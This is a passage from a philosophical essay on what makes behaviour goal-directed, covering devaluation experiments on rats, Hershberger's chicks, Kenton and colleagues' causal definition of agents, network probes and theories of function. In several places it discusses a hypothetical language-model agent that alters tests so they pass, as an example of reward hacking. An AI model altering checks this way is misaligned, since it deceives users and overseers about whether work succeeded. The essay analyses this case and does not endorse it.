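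Later experimenters used two levers, one for food pellets and one for a sugar solution, and let rats eat or drink their fill of one reward before the test. Undamaged rats pressed the lever for that reward less, but rats with damage to the core of the nucleus accumbens, a structure deep in the brain, pressed both levers less. The damage is an intervention inside the system, and its effect suggests that this region helps connect the value of a particular reward to the action that produces it.

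Long training can remove the effect of devaluation. Adams reported in 1982 that rats with extensive practice kept pressing for food they had learned to dislike. Dickinson later argued that this happens because a well-trained rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes its food supply, and not because of the amount of practice itself. He pointed out that rats also form habits after little training if their rate of pressing hardly affects how often food arrives, as with a lever that delivers food at most once a minute.

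A negative result is harder to interpret, because the intervention may not have changed the animal's desire. Heyes and Dickinson describe an experimenter who expects that making hungry rats thirsty instead will change how much they want sugar solution. Rats have to learn what a reward is worth to them in each state, so they change their pressing after such a shift only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. If the rats press as before, an experimenter who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude that their pressing is not goal-directed.

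### Chicks that chase their food away

To test the condition about knowledge, an experimenter has to change what an action brings about. *An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) reports such a test with 40 hungry chicks, four days old when training began, in a straight runway with a food cup. A tracking device moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For half the chicks it moved the cup twice as far as they walked, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. A 5-centimetre step towards the cup moved it 10 centimetres away and widened the gap by 5, while the same step away from the cup made it follow and narrowed the gap by 5.

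For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could approach it normally but had to walk further. In each half of the experiment, the device moved only the cup for some chicks and everything the chick could see for others. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food each time. On the last day it had ten more trials with the device switched off.

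| What moved | Distance compared with the chick's | Successful trials | Successful trials with the device off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cup only | Half | 99% | 100% |
| Cup only | Twice | 35% | 100% |
| All the visible surroundings | Half | 94% | 96% |
| All the visible surroundings | Twice | 22% | 97% |

The chicks could evidently cope with a moving cup, but not with one that reversed the effect of walking towards it. Some ran after it so fast that they slipped and fell. When only the cup moved, nearly every chick mastered the task at some point, mostly by heading for a piece of glitter tape that marked where they would meet the cup. Then they began turning to the cup too early, chased it away, and got worse.

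One chick whose whole surroundings moved did much better, succeeding on 54 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up and sidestepped until the tape above the cup was in front of it, then lowered its head to eat. If it lowered its head too soon, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

Hershberger took his results as support for the feedback theory of the psychologist William Powers. On this theory, the chick does have a goal: it selects something to approach, and its muscles automatically reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. When the device reverses the effect of the chick's steps, this correction increases the difference. Heyes and Dickinson instead conclude that the chick was not approaching the food in order to get it, because it should then have stopped when approaching drove the food away.

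The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks still got the food on about 30 per cent of trials, which might have been enough to sustain a belief that approaching it works. Heyes and Dickinson replied with data from a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and that pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food on any trial when it pecked. At first it pecked on every trial, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Once it stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

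Occasional success cannot explain this pattern, because the pecking returned after trials in which the pigeon had got food by *not* pecking. The reply is convincing for the pigeon but less conclusive for the chicks, which were very young and had never known any other runway. A person who puts on goggles that swap left and right also reaches the wrong way for a cup at first, but we would not conclude that they don't want it. The chicks may well have wanted the food, but the experiment shows that they did not choose their approach because of the effect it would have.

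Allen and Bekoff also thought that Heyes and Dickinson paid too little attention to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. But a reflex and a choice are hardest to tell apart in natural surroundings. Natural selection has made approaching food a good rule for chicks, so an ordinary chick looks rational whether it is acting by reflex or by choice. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that experimenters have to use arrangements that chicks do not meet in nature.

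### What the mouse would do if the ice were different

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) extend this reasoning to any system. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would set different ones if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues think a measure based only on what a system actually does could wrongly classify the rock as an agent.

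In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares in a row and steps left or right. The floor is icy. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

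and if it steps left, its chance is 0.30.

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Here one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. This graph would be the same for a mouse that didn't care about cheese, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer. Each variable gets a mechanism, which is the rule for how it depends on the variables that directly affect it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the one for its position is the chance of slipping, and the one for getting the cheese is where the cheese usually is. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second when everything else stays fixed.

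To find these arrows, an experimenter changes one mechanism, keeps it that way for many trials, and waits for the mouse's behaviour to settle. A single-trial change would reveal nothing about the policy, because the mouse would have to choose before it could learn of the change.

Suppose one mouse steps whichever way gives it the better chance of getting cheese. Another steps towards the side where the cheese usually is, regardless of what effect its steps have, much as the chicks ran towards the cup.

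| The experimenter's change | Chance of cheese after stepping left | Chance after stepping right | Mouse that seeks the better chance | Mouse that follows the cheese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.30 | 0.70 | Right | Right |
| The cheese is on the left 90% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left | Left |
| The mouse slips 75% of the time | 0.70 | 0.30 | Left | Right |
| A device carries the mouse to a random side | 0.50 | 0.50 | No reason to prefer either | Right |

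Moving the cheese changes both mice's policies, so that intervention alone does not distinguish them. The device in the last row does, because it cuts the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the experimenter then moves the cheese to the left, the first mouse has no reason to change what it does, but the second will switch to the left. Kenton and colleagues count a choice as a decision only if the policy stops responding to the cheese once the choice has no effect. The second mouse fails this test because it still responds to the cheese when its choice cannot affect where it ends up.

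The experimenter can identify the mouse's goal in a similar way. Suppose the cheese now arrives at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up. If the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. No variable in the graph is downstream of the cheese, so the procedure labels getting the cheese as the goal. That label depends on which variables the graph contains. If someone added hunger, and the mouse stopped adapting whenever cheese no longer relieved its hunger, the cheese would turn out to be a means too.

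Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct graph under five assumptions. Two are very demanding: every agent must respond optimally after every intervention, and the experimenter must be able to give each variable any deterministic rule. The hungry rats that became thirsty violated the optimality assumption, because they could not account for a value they had not yet learned. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still identify an agent's decisions if the agent can notice the changes and respond, but it may also identify decisions where there are none.

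The definition also depends on what counts as changing a policy. We could describe a mouse's whole life by one rule that specifies what the mouse does after each possible series of experiences. That rule would stay the same even as the mouse learned about the ice. In their example, Kenton and colleagues define the policy as what the mouse does on a single trial, so earlier trials can change it. This works well when there are clear trials, but it becomes a problem for a system that learns and acts in a single long run.

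### Does equal behaviour mean equal goals?

Most of these interventions take place outside the system, although they are meant to reveal a cause inside it. They show how the system would behave in more circumstances than anyone would normally see. A system could presumably pass every such test without containing anything that represents an outcome.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that raises this problem for intelligence. Its programmers list every sensible conversation of a certain length. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. Its answers would be as sensible as a person's, yet Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

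The same method works for goals. Someone could write a table showing which way a cheese-seeking mouse would turn after every series of smells it might meet. With two possible smells at each of ten junctions, the table needs 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 entries. If the table also covered every intervention an experimenter might make, a machine that only looked up its next turn would behave exactly like the mouse.

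Some AI safety researchers accept that such a machine would be as goal-directed as the mouse. They argue that people ask whether an AI system is goal-directed because the answer helps to predict how safe and capable it will be, and that both depend only on what the system does. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, differences in their workings would not affect these predictions. On this view, the definition of a goal should mention only behaviour. A program's code is still very important evidence, because nobody can observe its behaviour in every situation.

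Other researchers reply that this argument does not establish the behavioural definition. Anger makes people more likely to throw punches, which is one reason to want to know who is angry, but it doesn't follow that anger is a pattern of punching. An angry person may go to bed instead, and a calm one may throw punches in a boxing ring. Similarly, a goal may help cause dangerous behaviour without being a pattern in that behaviour. Defenders of the behavioural definition answer that if someone pretending to be angry acted in every situation as an angry person would, the pretence would not matter for predicting punches. This is true, but we ask what people want so that we can help them get it, as well as to predict what they will do.

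Another reply is that the table is too remote from any real system to guide a definition. If the mouse meets 100 junctions instead of ten, the table needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰ entries. Any machine that people could build to match a generally capable agent over a wide range of situations would probably have to process information in much the same way as the agent. In practice, the full version of the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible continuations of the game, while one of its networks can play well on its own without any search. It would be difficult to tell from a few games which was playing, but knowing would help you predict its moves in positions you had never seen.

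The two sides therefore agree about the evidence. They disagree about a case that never occurs, in which the record of behaviour is complete. The table and the mouse also differ in a way an experimenter could observe. Changing one entry in the table alters only the turn the machine makes after one particular series of smells. If you could change a mouse's expectation about where the cheese is, you would change every turn that depends on it, including turns along routes the mouse had never taken. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervention-based tests for a distinction of this kind, between systems that only appear to have goals and mechanisms that store and stabilise information about goals.

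### Reading goals from a network

Altering a mouse's expectations is difficult. Artificial neural networks are easier to study because researchers can read and change every number in them. A network's weights are lasting values that training adjusts, and its activations are temporary values that it computes for each input. Researchers can train a smaller program, called a probe, to recover some fact about the network from its weights or activations. If goals are causes inside a network, a probe might find them.

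The program that Xu and Rivera used to tell apart versions of Llama 2 was a probe of this kind. They trained versions with a signal from one word-fragment in each text, from ten, or from every fragment. One probe was trained to distinguish the one-fragment and all-fragment versions by their activations. When tested on versions trained on a different set of mathematical problems, it placed the ten-fragment version between the other two, although it had not been trained on any ten-fragment version. Another probe, trained only on the ten-fragment and all-fragment versions, correctly rated the one-fragment version's signal as sparser than either of theirs.

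The probes therefore detected something that varies by degree. But Xu and Rivera did not test whether the activity the probes read influences what the model does. The activity could predict the model's behaviour without causing it, as a barometer predicts storms. To show that a pattern inside the model is a goal in the causal sense, they would have to change the pattern and see whether the model started to pursue something else.

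Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that researchers can find goals inside networks at all. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of points, but the clouds had different centres and spreads in each task. They then trained a probe on the raw weights of some of the networks to identify which task each had learned, and tested it on the rest. The probe did no better than chance, and a more flexible, non-linear probe also failed. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in networks, because a network can achieve the same thing with many different sets of weights. They admit that the failure might instead be due to the kinds of probe they used.

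They give this admission too little weight. A network's weights determine how it sorts every point. If the two tasks require different sorting, running a network on a few sample points would show which task it had learned, so the weights must contain this information even if a probe cannot extract it. If the tasks do not require different sorting, the network's behaviour would not reveal its task either, and the probe had nothing to find. Either way, the result does not show that goals leave no trace in the weights.

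A probe can miss information that a network's weights contain. For example, if a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, its output depends only on the product *ab*. If one task needs a product of 6, networks that have learned it might have the weights (2, 3) or (−2, −3). If another needs −6, they might have (2, −3) or (−2, 3). Neither weight alone identifies the task. A probe that can only add up multiples of the two weights cannot separate the tasks, but one that multiplied the weights together always would. Rajcic and Søgaard's non-linear probe could in principle learn such a combination, but it had to do so from at most 1,000 examples, and from networks with more than two weights.

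The test does show that a probe trained on some networks may be useless on others that learned the same task from scratch. This is consistent with Xu and Rivera's more encouraging result, because all their networks were versions of a single model, so a pattern in one was likely to appear in the same place in another. The test provides little evidence about probes that researchers train and use on one network as it responds to different situations. It is also unclear whether the 1,000 networks had any goals to find, since they sorted points but took no actions and had no outcome to bring about.

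Rajcic and Søgaard have better arguments that do not rely on this experiment. A mouse might look for cheese by looking for something yellow, in which case nothing inside it would correspond to cheese itself. They also cite recordings from mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task rather than the particular goal at the end. Such cases count against the idea that every goal is an internal picture of the outcome, but not against internal causes in general. Adams and Dickinson's rats pressed the lever less when the food lost its value, so something in them must have linked the lever to that food, whatever form the link took.

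### How the four cases fare

The slope under the marble determines where it goes next, regardless of what that movement will lead to, and nothing in the marble represents the bottom of the bowl. If you cut a small dent in the side of the bowl, a marble that rolls slowly into it will stay there, although it could reach the bottom by first rolling over the dent's edge.

The thermostat contains a setting that stands for an outcome. If you turn the dial from 20 degrees to 17, the room cools to 17, so the setting is a cause of the thermostat's behaviour, and one that anyone can alter. But the thermostat is not sensitive to what its switching brings about. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would still switch the device on whenever the room was too cold, making it colder, just as the chicks drove their food away by running towards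 it.

Kenton and colleagues therefore deny that an existing thermostat is an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooling device. But this criterion is too broad. If a plumber picks a rock to block a pipe, and would have picked a larger one for a wider pipe, then the rock together with the process that put it there also counts as an agent. In both cases it seems simpler to say that the person had the goal.

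The rat has the strongest claim of the four to having a goal, provided it has not practised for too long. Its pressing depends on how much it values the food now, even when the lever no longer delivers any. If it practises until pressing becomes a habit, it may keep making the same movements without that goal. On the causal view, then, we should attribute a goal to an animal's action at a particular time, not permanently to the animal.

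The language-model agent is harder to judge. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour by trial and error, would change their policy only if someone retrained them. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy. A language-model agent's weights are usually fixed after training too, but it can learn about a change from what it reads during a task. If the command that used to run the tests now deletes files, an agent that discovers this and stops using the command is responding to what its action would do, even though its weights stay the same.

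Researchers could also devalue the outcome. Halfway through the task, the user might tell the agent that the tests are out of date and that only a working program matters. If the agent kept changing code just to pass those tests, it would resemble the rat that keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. If it stopped, its earlier edits probably depended on the value of passing the tests. Researchers would still have to probe the agent's activations and then alter them to find out what inside the agent carries that value.

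## The view that only some systems have goals of their own

If researchers found the pattern of activity that makes a language-model agent try to pass its tests, and could strengthen or weaken it at will, they would have found a cause of the agent's behaviour. Some philosophers would still deny that the agent has a goal of its own, on the grounds that a failed test is bad only for the user.

### Failure for the system itself

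Most people would say that a thermostat is broken if it holds a room at 23 degrees instead of 20. But if a goal is whatever a system corrects towards, the thermostat is succeeding. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama find the same fault in any theory that simply equates a goal with an attractor, a state that a system settles into from many starting points. Under such a theory, a system's goal is wherever it ends up, so it can never fail, and the primary goal of every living thing is to die.

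Theories based on choice or prediction have a milder form of this problem. A mouse that turns away from the cheese nine times out of ten may prefer to avoid cheese, or it may want cheese and be bad at getting it. The second description requires a standard that the mouse's behaviour can fall short of.

The faulty thermostat also falls short of a standard, but that standard comes from what the people in the room want. If they had wanted 23 degrees, the same device would have been working properly. A rat that cannot find food starves regardless of what anyone else wants. This contrast is the main reason for thinking that only some systems have goals of their own. Philosophers disagree about where the rat's standard comes from.

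### What a trait is for

Tugby argues that a theory of function has to explain why a severely diseased heart is defective and a wooden spoon is not, although neither can pump blood. The selection account explains the difference by their histories. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood and so helped animals survive and reproduce, while spoons have no such history.

Larry Wright gave an early version of this account in 1973. He proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Hearts make a thumping noise, but they are not there because they thump, so thumping is not their function. Similarly, Wright held that an animal does something for the sake of an outcome if the behaviour tends to bring that outcome about, and occurs because it tends to do so.

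The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed the idea in the 1980s. On her account, a thing's proper function is what its ancestors did that explains why copies of them still exist. A thing can therefore have a function that it fails to perform, as nearly all sperm fail to fertilise an egg. The account also covers behaviour that no ancestor produced. A chameleon on an unusual carpet may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. Because natural selection favoured the mechanism for matching skin to background, the pattern's function is to match the carpet. A rat in a new maze can have a new goal in much the same way, because natural selection favoured mechanisms for learning where food is.

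Explaining a part's function by its evolutionary history can also give the wrong result. Whales still have a pelvis, and some fish that live in darkness still have eyes, so the account seems to give these parts functions that they no longer perform. A defender can reply that only recent selection counts. It is harder to account for parts that seem to have functions they were not selected for. Sea turtles dig nests with their flippers, and digging seems to be one of the things flippers are for, even if natural selection shaped them only for swimming. The flippers' history matters even less to the turtle's goal, since a turtle scooping out sand on a beach is trying to make a hole either way.

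A rat that presses a lever out of habit raises a further difficulty. It presses because pressing brought food in the past, so its behaviour fits Wright's definition. But if it now dislikes the food and presses anyway, it is no longer pressing to get food by the standard of the devaluation test. The selection account explains why the habit exists, but it may not explain what the rat is after now.

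### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, called Swampman, walks from the swamp to Davidson's house and appears to greet his friends. Davidson thought Swampman could not really recognise anybody, because he had never met them.

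The selection account has to go further. Swampman has no ancestors, and nothing has selected any of his parts or habits. The account therefore implies that his legs are not for walking, and that when he is thirsty and goes to the kitchen, the trip is not for the sake of water. It also implies that his heart would not be malfunctioning if it stopped.

Millikan accepted that such an accidental double would have no beliefs or purposes. Defenders of her view compare the case to a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical make-up. The liquid is not water, and our inclination to call it water does not show that it is. Similarly, they say, biologists and psychologists discover what purposes are by studying real animals, all of which have a history. Swampman's deficiency would also not last long. If he learns on his first day that the left tap gives hot water, and keeps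 turning it for that reason, Wright's two conditions soon apply to his turning it.

The comparison with water is reasonable but limited, because a chemist could test the strange liquid and tell it from water, whereas nobody could tell Swampman from an ordinary person by examining him. If you locked the kitchen door, he would try the bathroom, and you would predict this by supposing that he wanted water. Swampman is as far-fetched as the table that lists a mouse's every turn, so the case should not settle the question alone. But the cases of Swampman, the turtle and the habitual rat together suggest that history explains how systems come to have goals, and that having a goal consists in something else.

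### Systems that keep themselves going

Barandiaran and Rama look for the source of a living thing's standards in how it works now. A living thing needs a constant supply of energy to hold together, and it uses this energy to maintain the parts that keep it supplied. The liver, lungs and veins rely on the heart's pumping for their upkeep, and the heart relies on them. This dependence sets a standard for the heart, including how fast it should beat. Swampman's heart meets the same standard from its first minute, even though it has no evolutionary history.

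Barandiaran and Rama extend this organisational account from bodies to behaviour. They suggest that a habit sustains itself because each repetition makes the next one easier. A single habit on its own would be more like a parasite than an agent. But an animal has a web of habits that support or undermine one another, and whatever the animal does can help or harm that web. They judge behaviour by how well it maintains the web, which depends on the body but is distinct from keeping the body alive.

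Many other goals lie between this most general goal and the smallest movement, and each is a means to the one above it. For example, somebody at a party wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The fridge and the pantry have none, so she tries a shop and then a café. If they have none either, she has to give up ginger ale and find some other way to feel at home at the party. For Barandiaran and Rama, goal-directed behaviour requires this ability to move between alternatives when something fails.

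On this view, goal-directed behaviour must meet three requirements. First, the goal must help to start or shape the behaviour. A walker who happens to find a 50-euro note was not walking in order to find it, but she does bend down in order to pick it up. Second, while the behaviour lasts, the agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method, which is roughly what older writers meant by persistence and plasticity. Third, the agent must move on to something else after success, and after failure it must adjust, try another way, or give up in favour of a goal that makes sense given its others. A faulty washing machine that repeats the same cycle for ever fails this third requirement.

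### The infant who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama apply their requirements to an error that the psychologist Jean Piaget made famous. An experimenter shows a toy to an infant between 8 and 12 months old and hides it at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the experimenter hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant goes to A again. More rounds at A make the error more likely, and infants stop making it around 12 months.

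An observer might conclude from the infant's movements that its goal is to reach A. When experimenters moved the box at A while infants were on their way to it, the infants changed course towards its new position. Infants also typically repeat the error for five to seven trials, so they choose A over B quite consistently.

Barandiaran and Rama hold that the infant wants the toy and has made a mistake. They point out that infants who have just searched in the wrong place look more at the people around them, and that measurements of infants' pupils in related tasks suggest surprise when an object is not where it should be. After some trials, infants begin to search at B. Experimenters have also told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants go straight from A to B once they find A empty. An infant who only wanted to reach A would have no reason to do any of this.

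To explain the error, they follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith. Earlier reaches to A leave a memory of that movement, while seeing the toy go to B leaves only a short-term memory. The two memories favour different movements, and the infant makes the habitual one. Several findings fit this explanation. Infants do much better if they search standing up after sitting for the earlier trials, and they make no robust error when the task involves only looking. If experimenters move them to the opposite side of the table after the trials at A, they succeed at B, because the same leftward reach now takes them there.

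So the error comes from poor coordination between a habit and the goal of getting the toy. This describes the error better than "the infant wants A", but Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge gaps in the evidence. They found no study that put obstacles in the infant's way during this task, and little on what infants do right after failing or when they give up.

A more serious difficulty is that none of this evidence concerns self-maintenance. An infant who misses a toy survives, and so does its web of habits. We recognise the failure from the infant's response to an empty box, but a robot could also detect that the box was empty and try the other one. Barandiaran and Rama would reply that a machine can record a failure that doesn't matter to it, because the failure has no consequences for anything it needs. This may be a real difference between robots and infants, but the A-not-B experiments do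 not test it.

### Mistakes as the mark of a goal

Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, also put failure at the centre, but they try to describe goal-directed activity without assuming anything about what produces it, such as a belief, a genetic program or even an internal goal. For them, the activity must be able to go right or wrong. It can go wrong, for example, by starting too early, stopping too late or responding to the wrong thing.

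Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the tiny cells that help start a clot, cannot detect an injury directly. They respond to a short sequence of amino acids on collagen, a protein that they reliably encounter when there is an injury. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a marker, something that indicates an object or event that may require action. Injuries take countless forms, but the marker is always the same and easy to detect.

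Eating also depends on markers. An animal stops eating partly because its stomach has stretched. Nutrients often take several hours to reach the body's tissues, so an animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much.

A system that responds to markers can make mistakes. A fatty plaque in an artery can present the amino acids that mark an injury when there is none, and the clot that forms may block the artery. Some parasitic chicks sing like the host birds' own young, and the hosts feed them. A Venus flytrap smells like food to a fly. In each case the system responds to the marker as usual, so a physical description of the response does not show that it is a mistake. To call a clot a mistake, we have to know what clotting is supposed to achieve. Hill and colleagues point out that a very different molecule would serve just as well as the usual marker if it led to clotting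 at the right times, while a nearly identical one might be fatal.

This explains how behaviour can be directed at one thing while responding to another, but it does not distinguish organisms from machines. A heat-seeking missile follows heat because heat usually comes from an engine, and a decoy flare exploits this just as the flytrap exploits the fly's sense of smell. "Mistakes in action" formally defines a marker only for organisms, their parts and their groups, but the idea of a mistake does not itself require that restriction. The definition also contains the word "goal", so it cannot be used to define a goal.

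*Biological Mistakes*, by Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, contrasts organisms with atoms and inorganic molecules, which follow physical law and make no mistakes. This is a good reason to exclude the marble from the systems with goals of their own. But a missile and a platelet can both go after the wrong target, even though the atoms they consist of make no mistakes.

### Goals as basic features of the world

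In *Teleology*, Tugby concludes that goals are real features of the world and that we may be unable to explain them without appealing to something already directed at an end. The other theories were meant to avoid this conclusion.

Tugby's argument starts with functions. He thinks the selection account is too narrow, because of cases such as the turtle's flippers. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is whatever it contributes to some capacity of the larger system. This is too broad, since the heart also contributes to the circulatory system's capacity to make a noise. Cummins answered that functions depend on which capacity a researcher is trying to explain, but critics object that hearts would have had the same function if nobody had studied them. Tugby prefers to say that a part performs a function when it contributes to a goal of the system it belongs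 to. Pumping blood counts as a function because it helps the animal survive, which making a noise does not. Functions therefore depend on goals, so we cannot use functions to explain what goals are.

Definitions of goals by behaviour face exceptions, such as the cat that leaves the mousehole for salmon. Tugby also asks whether the cat has the goal of catching a mouse because it would pounce if one appeared, or would pounce because it has that goal. A theorist who wants to define goals by behaviour needs the first answer. But something about the cat must make it true that it would pounce, and its goal is the obvious candidate.

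Explaining the cat's directedness by a representation inside it may only raise the same problem again. A representation can be about a mouse that does not exist, and being about something absent looks very like the directedness that needed explaining.

Tugby therefore suggests that we stop trying to explain directedness away. Many philosophers of science already believe in powers, which are properties that consist at least partly in what a thing is able to do. Salt has the power to dissolve in water even if it never gets wet. It has that power now, but we cannot say what the power is without mentioning dissolving. Tugby proposes that many cases of goal-directedness rest on powers of this kind, in systems complex enough to adapt on the way to an end. On this account, a system can have a goal it never reaches, and nothing in the future has to act on the present.

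This proposal deals with unreached goals more directly than any definition based on behaviour. But salt has no goal of dissolving, so having a power directed at an outcome is not enough for having a goal. The cat differs from the salt in how it is organised, which the rival theories were trying to describe. Austin, Oderberg and Hill (2025), in *On the Nature of Mistakes in Nature*, add that a theory of powers does not seem able to account for mistakes. Salt that fails to dissolve in oil has made no mistake. They turn instead to causal feedback and to what makes an organism flourish.

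It is also unclear what evidence could support Tugby's view over its rivals. He accepts that behaviour can be evidence of a goal, so an experimenter would run the same tests and expect the same results whichever view they held. The case for basic goals depends on the failure of attempts to explain them, so it would weaken if one succeeded.

Tugby's realism also leaves room for machines to have goals. He thinks thermostats are arguably goal-directed, and he takes seriously the point that a machine's goal can differ from its designer's. Anyone who wants to deny that machines have goals therefore needs an argument beyond his realism.

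### Goals at one remove

In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) distinguishes extrinsic from intrinsic purpose, a distinction he traces back to Aristotle and Kant. A knife has an extrinsic purpose because somebody made it or uses it to cut, whereas an organism has intrinsic purposes because it directs itself towards its own growth, survival and reproduction. Nahas argues that theorists who modelled organisms on machines got the relationship backwards, since a goal has to originate in an agent and the purposes of machines therefore presuppose those of organisms.

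Barandiaran and Rama also hold that designers or users typically assign an artefact its goal. They accept that such a system may be goal-directed but deny that it is purposeful in the way a living agent is. Oderberg (2025) writes of a "derivative 'life'" that would disappear without users and creators. On this view, a language-model agent that repairs a program is a very elaborate tool, and the goal belongs to the people who trained it to complete tasks and the person who asked for the repair.

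The history of such an agent does not fit this view neatly. Behaviour that remains after reinforcement learning is there partly because it brought reward, which is selection in Wright's sense. Suppose the agent was rewarded whenever all the tests passed, and it sometimes earned the reward by altering the tests. On the selection account, altering the tests is then for making them pass, although neither the developers nor the users wanted that. Few people would say that a sheepdog rounding up sheep is pursuing only the breeder's goal, even though breeders chose which dogs to mate. This comparison weakens the objection that the selection was the developers' because they chose the reward.

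Organisms did not choose their goals either. A rat did not decide to be hungry, and people did not decide to want company. If a goal counted as derived whenever something outside the system had put it there, no animal would have goals of its own. Dependence on a creator would also rule out animals, since a rat would not exist without its parents, just as a language-model agent would not exist without its developers. And an agent that somebody left running overnight would carry on if its user died.

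Defenders of the distinction do better to argue from what is at stake for the system, and here their case is strong. The agent does not maintain the computer it runs on or rebuild its own weights, and its survival does not depend on whether the program works. A company may withdraw a model that performs badly, but then the company, rather than the model, connects success to survival. This argument does not exclude all possible machines, since a robot that had to find its own power and replace its own worn parts would come much closer to meeting the organisational standard.

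However, whether a goal is an agent's own seems to make no difference when predicting what the agent will do. Someone in the path of a missile needs to know what it is tracking, and learning that the goal was really the launch crew's would not help them. Whose goal it is matters more when we ask who is responsible for the damage, or whether helping a system reach its goal benefits the system.

Some goals are also neither "own" nor "derived". If an AI agent alters tests that its user wanted it to leave alone, nobody gave it that goal, so the goal is not derived. If nothing is at stake for the agent, the goal is not its own in the organisational sense either. The same is true of the faulty thermostat that holds a room at 23 degrees. Attributing an AI agent's goals to its makers and users fits the cases where it does what they want, and is least helpful where it does something else.

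### What the three accounts imply for the test cases

| System | Selection account | Organisational account | Goals as basic features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marble | No goal | No goal | At most a very slight degree of goal-directedness |
| Thermostat | Its designers selected it for keeping a set temperature | A derived goal | Arguably goal-directed |
| Rat | Presses for food, even out of habit | Has goals of its own, but blind repetition does not count | Goal-directed |
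| Language-model agent | Directed at whatever training rewarded | A derived goal at most | Probably goal-directed if a thermostat is |

All three accounts treat the rat as a clear case, but they disagree about when its pressing counts as goal-directed. A rat that keeps pressing for food it dislikes still meets Wright's conditions, because getting food in the past explains the habit. For Barandiaran and Rama, the answer depends on what the rat does when pressing brings nothing useful. If it kept pressing, it would resemble the washing machine in this respect, although it would still have other goals of its own.

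The selection account yields the most specific answer about the language-model agent, but applying it requires the training record. If training rewarded passing tests by any means, then passing tests is what the agent's behaviour is for. If training also penalised altering the tests, the behaviour might instead be for producing working code. An observer who had only the finished agent would have to infer the goal from what the agent does.

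## Can behaviour show which goal a system has?

An observer who sees only a system's behaviour has to infer its goal. Usually several goals fit the behaviour, as they did for Scheffler's cat at the mousehole. Sometimes another experiment would show which goal the system has, but in other cases no amount of observation would.

### This cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger

Suppose a mouse has run through a maze to a piece of cheese every day for a week. The mouse seems to want the cheese, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that this could mean many things. The mouse may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. All of these goals fit a week of successful runs.

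The problem of granularity arises because we can describe a goal by a list of conditions, such as "it is cheese" and "the mouse can eat it today". Each condition we add gives a new goal, but the old and new goals predict the same behaviour whenever the added condition is true. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make that condition false.

| Possible goals | Experiment | Result that would separate them |
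| --- | --- | --- |
| This piece, or any cheese | Move the piece elsewhere in the maze and leave a similar one in its place | A mouse that wants this piece goes on searching |
| Cheese, or an end to hunger | Let the mouse eat its fill of grain first | A mouse that only wants to end its hunger ignores the cheese |
| Cheese now, or cheese for later | Lock the cheese in a box that will open tomorrow | A mouse that only wants cheese now leaves the box alone |

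The grain experiment works like Dickinson's devaluation test, and like the procedure that Kenton and colleagues use to tell goals from means.

It is much harder to know which conditions might be part of a goal than to test the ones already listed. Ten conditions, each of which may or may not be part of the goal, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible goals, but an experimenter who can vary the conditions one at a time needs only ten experiments. Rajcic and Søgaard also ask whether cream cheese would do, and whether the mouse would be satisfied with the legal rights to the cheese. Nobody could think of every such question in advance.

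An observer doesn't have to answer every question about which goal a system has. A mouse cannot tell who owns a piece of cheese, so "cheese" and "cheese that belongs to it" predict the same behaviour in every maze, and there is little reason to say it has one goal rather than the other. Other questions can wait until somebody plans to put the mouse in a situation where the answer matters, though there is a risk that it will end up in one without anyone planning it.

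### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

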